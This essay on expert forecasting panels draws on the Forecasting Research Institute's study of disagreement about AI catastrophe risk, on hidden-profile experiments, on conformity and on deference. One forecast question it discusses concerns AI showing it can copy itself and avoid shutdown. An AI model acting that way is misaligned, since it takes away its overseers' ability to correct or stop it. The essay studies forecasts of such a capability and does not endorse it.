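Rosenberg and colleagues imagine someone who puts the risk at 20%, gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise the risk to 28% if it did. After a "no", this person's risk estimate must be 15.7%. A standard formula from information theory reproduces the value they give for this question:

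value = chance of yes × d(risk if yes) + chance of no × d(risk if no)

d(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the current risk, and d is zero if the answer would leave the estimate unchanged. Answering the question is worth only 2.1% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, but it would still have been among the concerned group's better cruxes.

The table gives each group's median risk estimate after a "yes" and after a "no" to four of the real questions.

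| Event by 2030 | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| War between major powers | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |

The question about copying and shutdown was the best for bringing the sides together. For a typical pair of opponents, the organisers expected the answer to cut the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Most of the other questions mattered to only one side, so investigating them would have done little to persuade the other side.

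The last two rows are about deference. Some of the events that would change people's views most were changes of mind by people they already trusted. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared. Relying on trusted peers in this way is reasonable, but it means a virologist may learn more from another virologist who has been persuaded than from several AI specialists.

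The Forecasting Research Institute reasons that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to close much of the gap, because if one could, they would already disagree less. An exception is when people agree on what an event would mean but not on whether it will happen. This is more likely on an uplift panel than in a debate about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Members of an uplift panel can agree to accept the result of a laboratory trial, but no event before 2030 can show whether the catastrophe will happen.

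### Understanding without agreement

After the project, the organisers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptics' case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both accounts said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk were mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the opposing case about as well. Some participants still felt misunderstood, but not hearing each other's arguments doesn't explain most of the gap between the groups.

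The groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and doubted long chains of theory, though they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and to the many species that died out after humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

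A similar difference could divide an uplift panel. An AI specialist may extend a trend in test scores to the laboratory, while a virologist wants evidence that beginners can succeed there. Explaining the trend again won't help if the virologist already understands it but doubts that it applies.

Running an experiment together may work better than debating. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One team discovered that its choice of analysis had partly caused the conflict with a rival theory. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, so the real success rate is probably lower.

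### Facts that only one person knows

Even people who are willing to learn can miss what their colleagues know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" experiments, in which they give everyone in a group shared facts that favour a worse option and give each member facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the better option only by combining the facts that members hold individually.

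Suppose two AI specialists and two virologists must say which of two models would help novices more. All four have seen three test results that favour Model A, and each also knows one fact that favours Model B:

- One AI specialist knows that B is better at reading photographs.
- The other knows that A saw some of the test questions during training.
- One virologist has watched B recommend the right materials.
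- The other has watched B catch a common mistake.

If every fact counts equally, each person has three reasons to choose A and one to choose B, so all four prefer A. But together they have three reasons for A and four for B. Averaging their private opinions would still favour A, even if the opinions were weighted by test scores.

Discussion can also fail to carry knowledge between fields, because facts that several people know have more chances to come up. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. If each person knows one fact the others don't, all four of those facts come up less than 1% of the time.

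Experiments have found the same tendency. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites their finding that groups often fail to share what only one member knows, and adds that groups tend to keep the option most members preferred before they talked. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek found that people were more likely to switch to the better option when the group didn't keep repeating shared information.

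Assigning someone to argue against the group's preferred option can help. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest the benefit may shrink when the hidden information is harder to piece together.

A panel that agrees from the start may need more help than one split between 40% and 4%, because the split is at least a sign that members know different things. Before the meeting, organisers could ask everyone to write down the most important fact behind their estimate that people in the other field probably don't know. The facilitator could then raise these facts before anyone discusses the test scores everyone has seen.

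### Pressure from the majority

Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, describe two ways a group can drift towards a false consensus. In an informational cascade, people doubt their own view because earlier speakers agreed on a different one. In a reputational cascade, they still believe their own view but keep quiet to avoid hostility or damage to their reputation.

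Private second estimates, as in Delphi and the IDEA protocol, mainly protect against experts conforming to protect their reputations. A virologist who sees nine AI specialists near 40% may still privately conclude that nine people are probably right, even if all nine relied on the same test score. The outlier on Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panel gave up a correct answer in much the same way.

Seeing other people's numbers can also make experts too sure of themselves. In the IDEA team's forecasting data, participants gave narrower ranges after discussion. Those who were more active in the discussion didn't reliably give narrower ranges, so Hanea and colleagues suspect the extra confidence came from seeing other people's ranges rather than from the discussion.

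People can change their estimates after seeing other numbers, even without hearing an argument. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public about human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When the researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. 80,000 Hours quotes Karger as unsure how to interpret such answers, and nobody has tried this on experts or superforecasters. Still, if an organiser shows a virologist the AI specialists' estimates before their reasons, the virologist's own estimate might shift in the same way.

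### Good and bad reasons to defer

Deferring is sometimes reasonable. Nobody on a joint panel can check everything the other field's experts say, so members have to decide whom to believe and on which questions.

The Great Barrier Reef study found that reputation is a poor guide to how well experts estimate, so a panel can't identify its best estimators by asking who is most respected. This doesn't mean that respected experts are worse than others.

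Among forecasters who had answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between confidence, measured by how narrow people's ranges were, and accuracy.

A better question is whether an expert regularly finds out if they were right. Wintle and colleagues explain that experts do well on predictable tasks with constant feedback. Weather forecasters are very accurate, and in nearly 20,000 observations of horse-race betting, the chances implied by people's bets almost perfectly matched how often the horses won. Experts do much worse when the task is irregular or the answer comes years later.

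By this standard, the panel should defer to the virologist about why a cell culture died and to the AI specialist about what a test score covers. Neither gets regular feedback on what unsupervised beginners achieve with a new model. This may be why virologists overestimated the beginners in Active Site's trial, even those without AI.

Specialists may also be too optimistic about their own technology, but a panel can't correct for this by lowering every estimate they give about their own field. The experts in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology but underestimated progress in AI.

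### How an organiser can tell what happened

Organisers need each member's private estimates from before and after the discussion, with separate estimates of what the model can do and what a novice can do with it. They should ask which fact or argument caused each change. Each side should also write out the other's case, and the other side should mark it without knowing who wrote it. People aren't always aware of why they changed their minds, so it also helps to ask a related question that nobody discussed.

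| What the organiser checks | Learned | Deferred | Understood but disagreed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Changes | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| Reason given | A particular fact | A person or the group's figure | A flaw in the argument | None, or the original reason |
| Other side's case | States it well | Often can't | States it well | Can't |
| Related question nobody discussed | Changes if the fact matters to it | Stays | Stays | Stays |

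For example, suppose the virologist raises their estimate from 4% to 10% after hearing that a new model recommends the right DNA pieces. If they have learned what the model can do, they should also raise their estimate for another task where beginners often choose the wrong pieces, but not for one that depends only on careful pipetting. If they raise both of these other estimates equally, they may have just become more optimistic about AI. If they change neither, they have probably copied the AI specialist's number.

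These checks show why estimates changed but not whether they improved. To test for improvement, the panel needs questions whose answers will soon be known, such as trial results that haven't been published yet. It also needs a comparison group, because thinking again may help by itself, as Dalkey's early experiment suggested. Organisers could randomly divide a large panel into three groups, with both professions in each. One group would reconsider alone, another would see only the other members' estimates, and the third would see the estimates and discuss the reasons for them.

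If the group that saw only numbers converged as much as the group that talked, but ended up less accurate, the discussion would have added knowledge. If all three groups improved equally, the benefit would have come from thinking again. With 12 people in a group, only a large difference would be detectable, so organisers would need to combine results from several panels. They would also need to keep the groups separate to avoid a problem that affected the forecasts of Active Site's trial. Those forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's predictions together, so nobody can now tell which narrowed their estimates.
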